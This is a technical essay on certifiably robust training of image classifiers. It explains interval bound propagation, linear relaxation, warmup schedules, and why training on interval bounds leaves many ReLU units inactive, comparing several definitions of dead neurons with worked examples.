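# Dead neurons and the choice of activation function in certifiably robust training

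## Certified robustness and interval bounds

A classifier is certifiably robust at an input if there is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes its prediction. Certified training methods produce neural networks for which such proofs are easy to find. The most successful of these methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network. In networks trained on these bounds, most units tend to end up stuck at zero, and many papers call such units dead. Some researchers have responded with new activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies to each unit's input). Others keep the usual activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z) for an input z, and change the training.

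### Attacks and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. For images, researchers usually assume that an attacker can change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The images the attacker can reach form a box around the original, called a ball of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm.

An attack is a search of that box for a misclassified image. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the network's loss and clips the result back into the box. Networks trained on the images it finds withstand attacks quite well. But a failed search proves nothing about the points it never visited. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, using a small digit classifier and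 ε = 0.1. The network still classified an "eight" correctly under the worst perturbation that PGD found with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search of the same box found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a "two".

A proof of robustness has to cover every point in the box, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard. Verifiers therefore come in two kinds. Complete verifiers can determine exactly whether the network is robust if they have enough time, but the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers compute bounds with little computation. These bounds are always valid but may be loose, so the verifiers sometimes fail to prove robustness on inputs where the network is robust.

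Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness over the whole box. Verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy, is an upper limit on the error that any attacker within the radius could cause. The error under an actual attack is a lower limit. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a network trained on handwritten digits that had a verified error of 7.02% at ε = 0.3 and an error of 6.05% under a 200-step PGD attack. The network's true worst-case error lies between those two figures.

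Networks trained only against attacks show a large gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports a PGD-trained network that withstood strong attacks on 72.41% of small colour photographs at ε = 2/255 but had a certified accuracy of roughly zero. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten, so the near-zero figure reflects how hard the network is to verify, and the network may well be robust on many of those images. The best certified network at the same radius classified fewer unperturbed images correctly (78.82% against 88.67%), but was certified on 64.41% of the test set.

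### Propagating an interval through a network

IBP carries the box forward one layer at a time, and for each unit it keeps only the smallest and the largest value that the unit could take. Most layers in a network are affine: they multiply their inputs by a weight matrix W and add a bias b. Convolutions are a special case. For these layers Gowal and colleagues describe each interval [l, u] by its centre μ and its radius r:

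μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and the primes mark the layer's output. At the network's input, μ is the image and r equals ε in every coordinate. If the activation function σ never decreases, as with ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, its smallest and largest values on the interval [l, u] are at the endpoints, so the interval becomes [σ(l), σ(u)]. Computing the bounds for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

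A network small enough to check by hand shows where interval bounds become loose. Its input is an image of two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, with ε = 0.2. Two hidden units compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂. The output m = h₁ − h₂ is the margin by which the correct class beats its only rival, so a positive m means a correct prediction.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP interval | True range |
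|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.2 | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| z₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 | [0.4, 1.2] | [0.4, 1.2] |
| z₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | [−0.2, 0.6] | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 | [0.4, 1.2] | [0.4, 1.2] |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | [0, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] |
| m | 0.5 | 0.7 | [−0.2, 1.2] | [0.2, 1.0] |

The bounds are exact up to the hidden layer but become loose at the output. The lower bound of −0.2 combines h₁ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with h₂ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single image satisfies both. Working through the two cases of the ReLU gives m = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), which never falls below 0.2 on this box, so the network is robust here but IBP cannot certify it. Intervals give the range of each unit but not how the units vary together, and in a deep network this loss of information accumulates from layer to layer.

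Interval bounds are easy to tighten at the last layer, where a classifier outputs a score (a logit) for each class. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the rival's logit from the correct class's logit into the final weight matrix and bound the margin directly. This can give a tighter bound than subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. Suppose the two logits in the example were h₁ + h₂ for the correct class and 2h₂ for the rival, so that the margin is still h₁ − h₂. Bounding the logits separately gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, while merging first gives −0.2 as before.

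### The three states of a ReLU unit

The interval [l, u] on a unit's input before the activation function, its pre-activation interval, puts a ReLU unit in one of three states. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, define them as follows, apart from the treatment of ties at zero:

- Inactive: u ≤ 0. The unit outputs zero everywhere on the box.
- Active: l ≥ 0. The unit passes its input through unchanged everywhere on the box.
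- Unstable: l < 0 < u. Whether the unit is on or off depends on the perturbation.

In the example, the first hidden unit is active and the second is unstable. A bias of −0.7 on the second would shift its interval to [−0.9, −0.1] and make it inactive.

A unit's state depends on the input and the radius ε. The same unit can be inactive around one image and active around another, and a larger ε can make either state unstable. The state also depends on the bounding method. Since IBP intervals may be wider than the true range in deeper layers, a unit that IBP marks as unstable may never actually switch. The opposite error cannot occur, so a unit that IBP marks as inactive is zero on the whole box.

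Unstable units make verification hard. If every unit is either active or inactive across the whole box, a ReLU network is an affine function there, and a verifier can find its minimum at once. Complete verifiers spend their time splitting unstable units into active and inactive cases, and the number of combinations can double with every split.

### Bounding a unit by two lines

Linear relaxation is the main alternative to intervals. It bounds the activation function on [l, u] with one straight line below and one above, so the bounds on a unit's output can vary with its input. Active and inactive units need no approximation, since ReLU is linear on their intervals. For an unstable unit the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN, the best-known method of this type, sets α = 1 when u exceeds |l| and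 α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. It then substitutes the lines backwards through the network until the output has a linear bound in the input pixels. In the example the upper line for the second unit is 0.75z₂ + 0.15, so m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15, and the smallest value of that bound on the box is 0.1. This is below the true minimum of 0.2 but positive, so the proof succeeds, whereas it failed with IBP's bound of −0.2. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that IBP is CROWN with both lines constant, at heights σ(l) and σ(u).

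CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks, but it can do far worse on networks trained with IBP. Zhang and colleagues verified one small digit classifier at ε = 0.3 with both methods and got a verified error of 10.68% from IBP and 65.26% from CROWN. Lyu and colleagues traced the problem to CROWN's lower line. With α = 1, this line drops below zero on the negative part of an unstable unit's interval, where IBP's constant line stays at zero, so neither line is tighter throughout. They tested this on 100 images with an IBP-trained network at ε = 8/255, using a less computationally intensive hybrid of the two methods. The default lines gave a verified error of 85.66%, against 70.10% for plain IBP, and lines chosen never to be looser than the constant ones gave 70.01%. Verified error therefore depends on both the network and the bounding method, and two papers' figures are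 comparable only if both used the same method or a complete verifier.

### Training on the bound

Certified training puts the bound into the loss function. For an input with correct class y, let m_i be the lower bound on the margin of y over class i. If every m_i is positive, the input is certified. The training loss, in the form that Gowal and colleagues introduced, is a weighted sum of two terms:

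L = κ · CE(clean logits, y) + (1 − κ) · CE(−m, y)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The second term treats the negated worst-case margins as logits, with the entry for y set to zero, and equals log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It is never smaller than the true worst-case loss on the box, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. Training on PGD attacks lowers a lower bound instead. In the two-pixel example, the clean loss is about 0.44, the true worst-case loss is 0.60 and the IBP term is 0.80. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is about 0.62.

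IBP gives loose bounds on an arbitrary network, but this matters less than researchers had expected, because training can find weights for which the intervals are tight. Gowal and colleagues cut the best verified error from 19.32% to 8.05% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on colour photographs at ε = 8/255, measured with a complete verifier. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that the second result required an extra adversarial loss, and that IBP without this loss reached 72.91%. Even so, IBP beat methods with much tighter bounds, and in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues still described IBP-based training as the approach with the best results.

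Certified training is slow because an untrained network has very loose interval bounds. The rule r′ = |W| r adds up absolute values, so the radius grows even when positive and negative weights largely cancel in the centre. Shi and colleagues calculated that under Xavier initialisation, a standard way of drawing the starting weights, a layer with 32,768 inputs makes the average interval about 45 times wider. A loss built on such loose bounds provides very little useful information for optimisation.

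The remedy is warmup, which raises ε gradually from zero to its target. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. As the box expands, the weights adjust to keep the intervals narrow. Meanwhile, κ usually falls from 1 to 1/2 or to 0, moving weight from the clean term to the certified one. (Zhang and colleagues call this phase "ramp-up" and reserve "warm-up" for the plain training before it.) The schedules can be very long. Zhang and colleagues trained normally on colour photographs for 320 epochs, or passes through the data, then raised ε over the next 1,600 and stopped at epoch 3,200. Shi and colleagues later needed only one epoch of plain training, 80 of warmup and 79 at the full radius. The target is often slightly above the radius used for testing, for example 8.8/255 for a test at 8/255.

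CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses linear relaxation to get through the difficult early phase. It computes intervals for all the hidden layers with IBP, then bounds the margins with a single backward pass of CROWN. That pass costs roughly as many forward passes as there are classes, where full CROWN would repeat the procedure for every hidden layer. The loss then uses a mixture of the two margin bounds:

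m = (1 − β) · m(IBP) + β · m(CROWN-IBP)

The weight β normally starts at 1 and falls to 0 during warmup, so training ends with pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between the two bounds was large when ε began to rise and close to zero by the end. With matching κ schedules, verified error fell from 8.47% to 7.02% on digits at ε = 0.3 and from 71.22% to 66.94% on photographs at ε = 8/255. At the smaller radius of 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout, and verified error fell further, from 55.21% to 46.03%.

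CROWN-IBP does not always outperform IBP. Mao and colleagues tuned both methods and used a newer version of CROWN-IBP that needs less computation. CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). By then, IBP had better initialisation and regularisation, which probably removed much of the early trouble that CROWN-IBP was designed to fix.

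### Datasets and networks

Nearly all of this research uses three image collections, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, and its nearly black-and-white images tolerate large radii, from 0.1 to 0.4. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255, that is, two or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Tiny-ImageNet has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, and the usual radius is 1/255. The best results of Mao and colleagues give an idea of how hard each setting is:

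| Dataset | ε | Accuracy after ordinary training | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 27.73% |

Two networks recur, DM-Large and CNN-7. DM-Large, from Gowal and colleagues, has five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 512 units before the output layer, with ReLU after each. On CIFAR-10 it has about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues used it for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. CNN-7 has seven convolutional and fully connected layers, counting the output, and more than 10 million parameters. Shi and colleagues settled on a version, also used by Mao and colleagues, in which batch normalisation follows every layer but the last. Batch normalisation shifts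 and rescales each unit's pre-activation using its mean and variance over a batch of training images, so it directly affects which side of zero the interval falls on.

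## What it means for a neuron to be dead

Papers on neural networks call a unit dead under at least four different conditions. Each requires the unit's output to be zero or nearly constant, but on a different set of inputs. If h(x) is the unit's output on an image x, the conditions are:

- Permanently dead: h(x) = 0 for every image in the data.
- Inactive around x: h is zero on the whole box around x. A verifier proves this by finding u ≤ 0.
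- Off at x: h(x) = 0 on the unperturbed image x.
- Nearly constant: h varies by less than some threshold over a chosen set of inputs.

In research on ordinary training, "dead" usually means permanently dead. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, describe the "dying ReLU" problem as units that come to output zero for every input. They prove that the probability that a ReLU network is dead approaches one as its depth grows. If every unit in a layer is dead, later layers receive the same values for every image, so the network gives every image the same scores. Experimenters can't check every possible input, so they use a data set. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, count a unit as dead if its output becomes zero on the entire training set and stays zero. They call a unit "inactive" when it is zero on the training set, whereas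 Shi and colleagues use that word for a unit's state on a single box.

The requirement that the unit stay dead matters because a unit can be dead at one training step and recover at the next. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a model of a single ReLU unit, relu(γ · tanh(θx)), trained on one example at a time. Suppose γ = θ = 1. An example at x = −1 gives zero output and zero gradient, so the step leaves the parameters unchanged. If the next example is at x = 1, the output is about 0.76, and training changes the parameters unless the output already matches the target. In ordinary training, units are often dead at individual steps but rarely stay dead throughout.

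In work on certified training, Lyu and colleagues call a unit dead for a given image if u ≤ 0, where u is the upper bound on the unit's pre-activation over the box of allowed perturbations around that image. Shi and colleagues call this state inactive. The unit outputs zero under every allowed perturbation of that image, but it may be active for other images.

Being off is a weaker condition than being dead, since a unit that outputs zero on the image itself may switch on elsewhere in the perturbation box. Some recent work on certified training reports model utilisation, the average share of units with nonzero output on unperturbed images.

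Defining a dead neuron as one with nearly constant output includes units stuck at a value other than zero. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a ReLU unit dead if it outputs the same value for every input. Most other activation functions flatten out gradually, so in practice the definition needs a threshold. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use |h(x)| < 0.01 on all the training data, but this only detects units close to zero and misses those stuck at values further from it.

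### How the conditions relate

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) introduces the term "dead set" for the inputs on which a ReLU unit outputs zero. A unit is off at x if its dead set contains x, inactive around x if its dead set contains the whole box around x, and permanently dead if its dead set contains all the data. A unit that is inactive around an image is therefore off at that image, and a permanently dead unit is off at every image in the data, but a unit that is off at one image may be neither inactive nor permanently dead. A permanently dead unit need not be inactive, because it can still switch on when an attacker perturbs an image in the data.

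The share of inactive units per image therefore says little about permanent death. Consider a layer of five units and a data set of five images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Unit 2 | inactive | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Unit 3 | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
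| Unit 4 | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| Unit 5 | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

Around every image, 80% of the units are inactive, yet no unit is permanently dead, and deleting any one of them could change the network's output on one of the images. Suppose instead that unit 1 is active on all five images and the other four units are inactive on all five. The share of inactive units is still 80% per image, but four of the five units are permanently dead, and deleting them would not change the network's output on this data. The average share of inactive units is the same in both layers, so distinguishing them requires tracking each unit across images.

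### Hard cases

The definitions differ on three kinds of unit. The first is positive only on images of trucks, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The second uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of returning zero as ReLU does. Its input is negative on all the data. The third outputs 0.7 for every image.

| Unit | Permanently dead? | Inactive? | Off? | Nearly constant? |
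|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on trucks only | No | Around most other images | On all other images | Not over the whole data set |
| Leaky ReLU, input always negative | No | By its interval, but its output isn't zero | No | Depends on the threshold |
| Fixed at 0.7 | No | No | No | Yes |

The truck unit responds only to trucks, so it is off on 90% of the images, because the ten classes are equally large. It may still be important for recognising trucks. If every unit in a network responded to only one class, about 90% of the units would be off on any image and none would be permanently dead.

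For the leaky unit, suppose the slope is 0.01 and the pre-activation interval is [−0.9, −0.1]. The output then lies between −0.009 and −0.001, so it is never zero. The unit also passes on 1% of the gradient it receives, so training can still move its weights. But the output varies by only 0.008, which is less than a threshold of 0.01. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call leaky units "almost dead" if their activations are negative across a large batch of images. When they removed such units during training, their networks matched or outperformed those from rival methods that also delete whole units. This suggests the removed units contributed little to those networks.

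A threshold on the output also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. With either ReLU or leaky ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 does not change the function the network computes. But the leaky unit's output would then range from −0.9 to −0.1, and the unit would no longer count as nearly constant. Conditions that require an exact zero avoid this problem, because a ReLU unit that outputs exactly zero still does so after rescaling.

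The unit fixed at 0.7 counts as active in any measure of utilisation, but it adds the same 0.7 times the outgoing weight to the next layer's input on every image. One could add this amount to the next layer's bias and delete the unit without changing the network's output. Such units can arise in a ReLU network if all the units in an earlier layer are dead, because later units then have fixed inputs, some of which may be positive.

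A unit that is constant on each box can still be useful if its value differs between boxes. If it outputs 0.7 everywhere in the box around one image and zero everywhere in the box around another, it distinguishes the two images, and no perturbation within the radius can change its output on either.

### Measurements in certified networks

Lyu and colleagues sorted the units of two DM-Large CIFAR-10 classifiers into the three ReLU states, layer by layer. They computed the intervals with IBP at ε = 2/255 and averaged the share of units in each state over 100 test images. Most units were inactive in the network trained with IBP at ε = 2.2/255, while more than 95% were unstable in the network with ordinary training.

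This contrast arises partly because the networks differ and partly because IBP intervals are far looser on an ordinary network, so many of the units counted as unstable there may never switch. Loose intervals don't inflate the count of inactive units in the IBP-trained network, which is, if anything, too low.

The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* contain similar plots for MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.4, with bounds computed at ε = 0.2. Most units were again dead in Lyu and colleagues' sense, both with ReLU and in two leaky ReLU networks, one with a fixed slope of 0.01 and one whose slope was gradually reduced to zero during training. In the fixed-slope network, "dead" means only that the whole interval lay below zero, so dead units still had small negative outputs.

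Shi and colleagues report exact shares for CNN-7 networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, with a target radius of 8/255:

| Network | Inactive | Active | Unstable (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 90.57% | 7.37% | 2.06% |
| With batch normalisation in every layer | 75.90% | 21.30% | 2.80% |

The error rates listed for the second network match those of Shi and colleagues' full method, so they are probably results for IBP with that method's initialisation and regularisation rather than for plain IBP. Shi and colleagues also observed that almost all units are unstable at the start of training and that most gradually become active or inactive. In a separate comparison, a network trained with CROWN-IBP without regularising the unit states had about 19% active units.

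These figures concern boxes around individual images, but they also put limits on model utilisation. An active unit is on at the image itself, apart from ties at zero, and an inactive unit is off. Only the few unstable units could be either. Utilisation on the same images must therefore have been between 7.37% and 9.43% without batch normalisation and between 21.30% and 24.10% with it. This reasoning gives almost no information about the ordinary network of Lyu and colleagues, because nearly all of its units are unstable.

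The figures that Shi and colleagues measured also give very little information about permanent death. A permanently dead unit is never active, ties aside, so anywhere from zero to 92.63% of the units in the network without batch normalisation can be permanently dead. A network with no permanently dead units, in which every unit responds to one class in ten, would have produced similar figures.

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues counted the permanently dead units in their certified networks. This leaves a gap in the argument by Shi and colleagues that too many inactive units will harm a network's capacity and block gradients. They cite Lu and colleagues on ordinary training, who analysed units that output zero for every input. A unit that is inactive around one image passes no gradient for that image, but it can still learn from others. The analysis by Lu and colleagues therefore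 fully supports the argument only if the same units are inactive around nearly every image, and averages per image can't establish that.

Counting dead units would take only one pass over the training images, recording each unit's largest output. A second pass with IBP could record each unit's largest upper bound. A unit is permanently dead if its largest output is zero. If its largest upper bound is also zero or less, it stays at zero under every allowed perturbation of every training image. A sample of the images might be enough. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that 512 training images were enough to identify dead units for their purposes on CIFAR-10, though a network with many units that respond to rare features might need more.

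### Dead units in ordinary training

Ordinary training also leaves many units off. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and estimated the probability that each unit's output was positive. At the end of training this probability was generally below 0.5, except in layers with skip connections, which carry a layer's input directly past it. It tended to fall from the first layers to the last. These figures are for unperturbed images, so utilisation is the right comparison. The certified network without batch normalisation had a utilisation of 7% to 9%, which looks low by comparison, but "below 0.5" covers a wide range and the architectures differ.

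Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured something closer to permanent death. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and counted the units whose output stayed within 0.01 of zero on the training data. The number rose suddenly early in training, and few units recovered later. By the end, a "significant fraction" of the network's 3,904 convolutional filters had died, particularly at high learning rates. Stronger regularisation also increased the number. They argue that few units recover because random variation in the gradients can push a live unit's weights until it dies, but a dead unit receives no gradient that could push it back.

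Dufort-Labbé and colleagues treat a whole convolutional filter, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, as one neuron. They count it as dead only if its output is close to zero at all positions on all images. The interval states of certified training apply to each position separately, because each position has its own lower and upper bound. A filter that detects a rare local pattern could therefore be inactive at nearly every position of nearly every image without counting as dead. This is another reason why a share of 90% inactive units may correspond to few permanently dead neurons. However, permanent death clearly occurs in ordinary training, and the published state counts do not rule out that it is common in certified networks.

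### Why tighter bounds barely help

Lyu and colleagues also found indirect evidence of inactive units by comparing verification methods. CROWN was too demanding for DM-Large because it needed more than 12 GB of graphics memory and took about half an hour per image on an ordinary processor. They therefore developed a less demanding version, linear bound propagation (LBP). CROWN works backwards to the input pixels. LBP goes back only one layer, then substitutes the linear lower and upper bounds it already has for each of that layer's units in terms of the pixels. Its computation grows linearly with the number of layers, while CROWN's grows quadratically. CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward pass for the output, much as CROWN-IBP does with intervals.

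On a DM-Large network with ordinary training, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave output intervals between one and three orders of magnitude narrower than IBP and CROWN-IBP over a wide range of radii. On a network trained with IBP at 8.8/255 and tested at 8/255, nearly all of this advantage disappeared. The following results use lines chosen never to be looser than IBP's constant ones:

| Method | Verified error | Mean lower bound on the margin |
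|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| LBP | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-IBP | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| CROWN-LBP | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

The paper gives the sample as 100 test images, but its error rates are not whole percentages, as they would be for 100 images. The rates therefore probably come from the full test set of 10,000, in which case CROWN-LBP certified only 12 more images than IBP. LBP certified no images with CROWN's usual lines.

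Lyu and colleagues attribute the small improvement to inactive units, for which IBP and LBP both set the lower and upper lines to zero. LBP can improve on IBP only at active units, where it uses the exact line instead of two constants, and at unstable units, where both methods keep a lower line of zero but LBP's upper line slopes. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit is unstable under IBP's bounds, so the improvements are large and accumulate over the layers. In a network where most units are inactive, LBP can improve on IBP at few units.

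Another possible explanation is that IBP training adjusts the weights so that constant lines give good bounds, in which case sloping lines might add little even if many units were active. A test by Lyu and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They took the IBP-trained network and replaced every ReLU with leaky ReLU, leaving the weights unchanged. They then increased the slope step by step and computed the mean lower bound on the margin over the first 100 test images.

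If inactive units explain the small improvement, replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU should widen the gap between IBP and LBP. With ReLU, both methods gave an output of exactly zero for the earlier unit, whose input interval is [−0.9, −0.1]. With a leaky slope of 0.01, IBP bounds the output by the constants −0.009 and −0.001, while LBP uses the exact line 0.01z. The difference at one unit is tiny, but in a large network the errors add up from layer to layer. The gap did widen as the slope increased, and at a slope of 0.01 LBP's lower bound was already much tighter than IBP's.

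The swap leaves the activation function unchanged for positive inputs, so the additional gap must come from units whose intervals lie at least partly below zero. Unstable units also contribute, because their lower line can now slope. But if they are as rare in this network as in those of Shi and colleagues, most of the effect comes from inactive units. The result supports Lyu and colleagues' explanation for this network, though it can't show whether the same units are inactive for every image. The bounds are computed for one image at a time, so permanently dead units and units that are active only around other images would have the same effect.

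## Why training on interval bounds makes neurons inactive

A ReLU unit whose pre-activation interval lies entirely below zero outputs exactly zero, so it adds no uncertainty to the next layer. Training on interval bounds rewards narrow intervals, and making a unit inactive shrinks its output interval to zero width. Shi and colleagues attribute the large share of inactive units in IBP-trained networks to this effect.

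### The pressure on one unit

Let c be the centre of a unit's pre-activation interval and w its half-width, so that l = c − w and u = c + w. The width of the interval after ReLU is:

- 0 if c ≤ −w (inactive)
- c + w if −w < c < w (unstable)
- 2w if c ≥ w (active)

With w = 0.5, three different centres give:

| Centre c | Interval before ReLU | Interval after ReLU | Output width | Slope of the width in c |
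|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | [−1.1, −0.1] | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | [−0.3, 0.7] | [0, 0.7] | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1.0 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | 1.0 | 0 |

The output width depends on c only while the unit is unstable, when it increases with c. Gradient descent on the width therefore lowers the centre of an unstable unit until the unit is inactive. The unit at c = 0.2 would become active if c rose by 0.3 and inactive if c fell by 0.7. Descent still lowers c, because making the unit active would widen its output from 0.7 to 1.0. For an active unit, descent on the width reduces w but does not directly change c.

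The certified loss depends on margins and not directly on widths, but it has the same asymmetry. In interval arithmetic, widening a unit's output interval can never improve a bound on the margin, so descent on the certified term can only push lower bounds up and upper bounds down. Both pushes reach an active unit. In an unstable unit, ReLU replaces the negative lower bound with zero, which blocks the upward push and leaves only the downward push on the upper bound u. For any single image, the certified term therefore never pushes an unstable unit towards the active state through the unit's own bounds.

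In the formula for u, each positive weight multiplies the upper bound of an incoming unit's output, and each negative weight multiplies the lower bound. After a ReLU layer, none of these bounds is negative, so pushing u down by gradient descent never raises an incoming weight. Positive weights shrink, and negative weights become more negative or stay as they are. The bias also decreases.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the second hidden unit is unstable, and its upper bound of 0.6 lowers IBP's bound on the margin to −0.2. Giving that unit a bias of −0.7 makes it inactive and raises the margin bound to 0.4, so IBP can certify the image.

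### What opposes the pressure

A network can't classify images if all its units are inactive. If it gives ten classes equal scores on every image, both terms of the loss equal ln 10, or about 2.30. The certified term can fall below this value on an image only if at least one margin bound is positive. This requires units whose outputs differ between images and, in some cases, stay above zero on the whole box. Once a unit is active, the certified term can therefore help keep it active by raising its lower bound.

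Before that point, only the clean term can directly raise an unstable unit, and only if the unit is active on the unperturbed image. This upward effect weakens as training reduces κ, the weight on the clean term, and disappears if κ reaches zero.

An unstable unit can also become active indirectly, when earlier layers narrow their intervals and so reduce w. The unit at c = 0.2 becomes active once w falls to 0.2, if c has not fallen in the meantime. Whether a unit with a positive centre ends up active or inactive therefore depends on whether w or c falls faster.

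### How widths compound over layers

Let Δ_i be the widths of the pre-activation intervals in layer i, and δ_i the widths after ReLU. The rule for affine layers gives

Δ_i = |W_i| δ_(i−1)

At initialisation the weights are random and symmetric around zero, so a centre of c is as likely as a centre of −c. The output widths for c and −c always add up to 2w. With w = 0.5, for example, they are 0.7 at c = 0.2 and 0.3 at c = −0.2. On average, ReLU therefore halves the width. Shi and colleagues combine the two steps into an expected growth factor per layer:

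E(Δ_i) / E(Δ_(i−1)) = (n/2) · E|W|

In the version of Xavier initialisation that they analyse, the average absolute weight is 1/(2√n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit, so the growth factor is √n/4. For the layer sizes in CNN-7 without batch normalisation, this is 1.3 (n = 27), 6 (n = 576), 8.5 (n = 1,152) and 45.25 (n = 32,768). Multiplying the factors for its six hidden layers, with the first doubled because no ReLU precedes it, gives a total growth of about 300,000. At ε = 8/255 a pixel's interval is 0.063 wide, so the average interval in the last hidden layer would be about 19,000 wide.

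Shi and colleagues also measured the growth in a CNN-7 with batch normalisation in every layer. The logarithm of the ratio of the average width at the last layer to that at the input was 16.29 in the first epoch and 11.90 a few epochs later. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio fell from about 12 million to about 150,000.

With intervals this wide, the certified loss depends almost entirely on the widths. The lower bound on a margin is the centre of its interval minus the radius, and the radius can be in the thousands while the centres differ by only a few units. The certified term also grows roughly linearly as the worst margin bound becomes more negative, so its gradient doesn't fade when the bounds are very loose. Early training therefore mostly shrinks the intervals. Smaller weights do this, and so does pushing units below zero, which removes their contribution to the next layer's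 widths.

Warmup limits the problem, but when Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with two warmup lengths, the shorter one left more units inactive. This is likely because a fast rise in ε widens the intervals faster than earlier layers can narrow them. Units then stay unstable for longer, and the certified term keeps pushing them toward inactivity.

A growing ε also affects units that are already inactive. If the half-width of the interval [−1.1, −0.1] doubles, the interval becomes [−1.6, 0.4] and the unit is unstable again. The certified term can then push the interval's centre further below zero.

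### Why inactive units stay inactive

For an image where u ≤ 0, the unit's output on the unperturbed image and both of its output bounds are zero. The unit's incoming weights and bias get no gradient from either term of the loss. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output or its bounds. The unit also passes no gradient back to the units that feed it, as *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) notes for ReLU units whose input is negative on all training samples.

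A unit that is inactive around only some images can become active around them again, because it has the same weights for every image and a gradient from one image can shift its interval on another. However, if the unit is unstable around the other images, the certified term pushes it down on those too. The unit is more likely to recover if a higher output reduces the clean term, or if it is active around some images and raising its lower bound improves their margins.

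Even a unit that is inactive around every image can become active again, because earlier layers continue to learn through other units and this changes its inputs. But no gradient directs these changes towards reviving the unit, so they may just as well push its interval further down.

Batch normalisation makes it harder for a unit to be off on every image. It subtracts the batch mean from the unit's pre-activations, so some of them must be positive unless they are all equal. The unit can be off on the whole batch only if the learned shift added afterwards is negative enough. Normalisation also makes each image's normalised value depend on the whole batch, so a gradient from an image where the unit is on can reach the pre-activations of images where it is off. But if the unit is inactive around every image in the batch, no gradient passes through it.

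Penalties on the size of the weights still shrink a unit's incoming weights towards zero when the loss provides no gradient. The unit's interval then narrows towards its bias, so the unit would eventually become active again if the bias is positive and stay inactive if it is negative.
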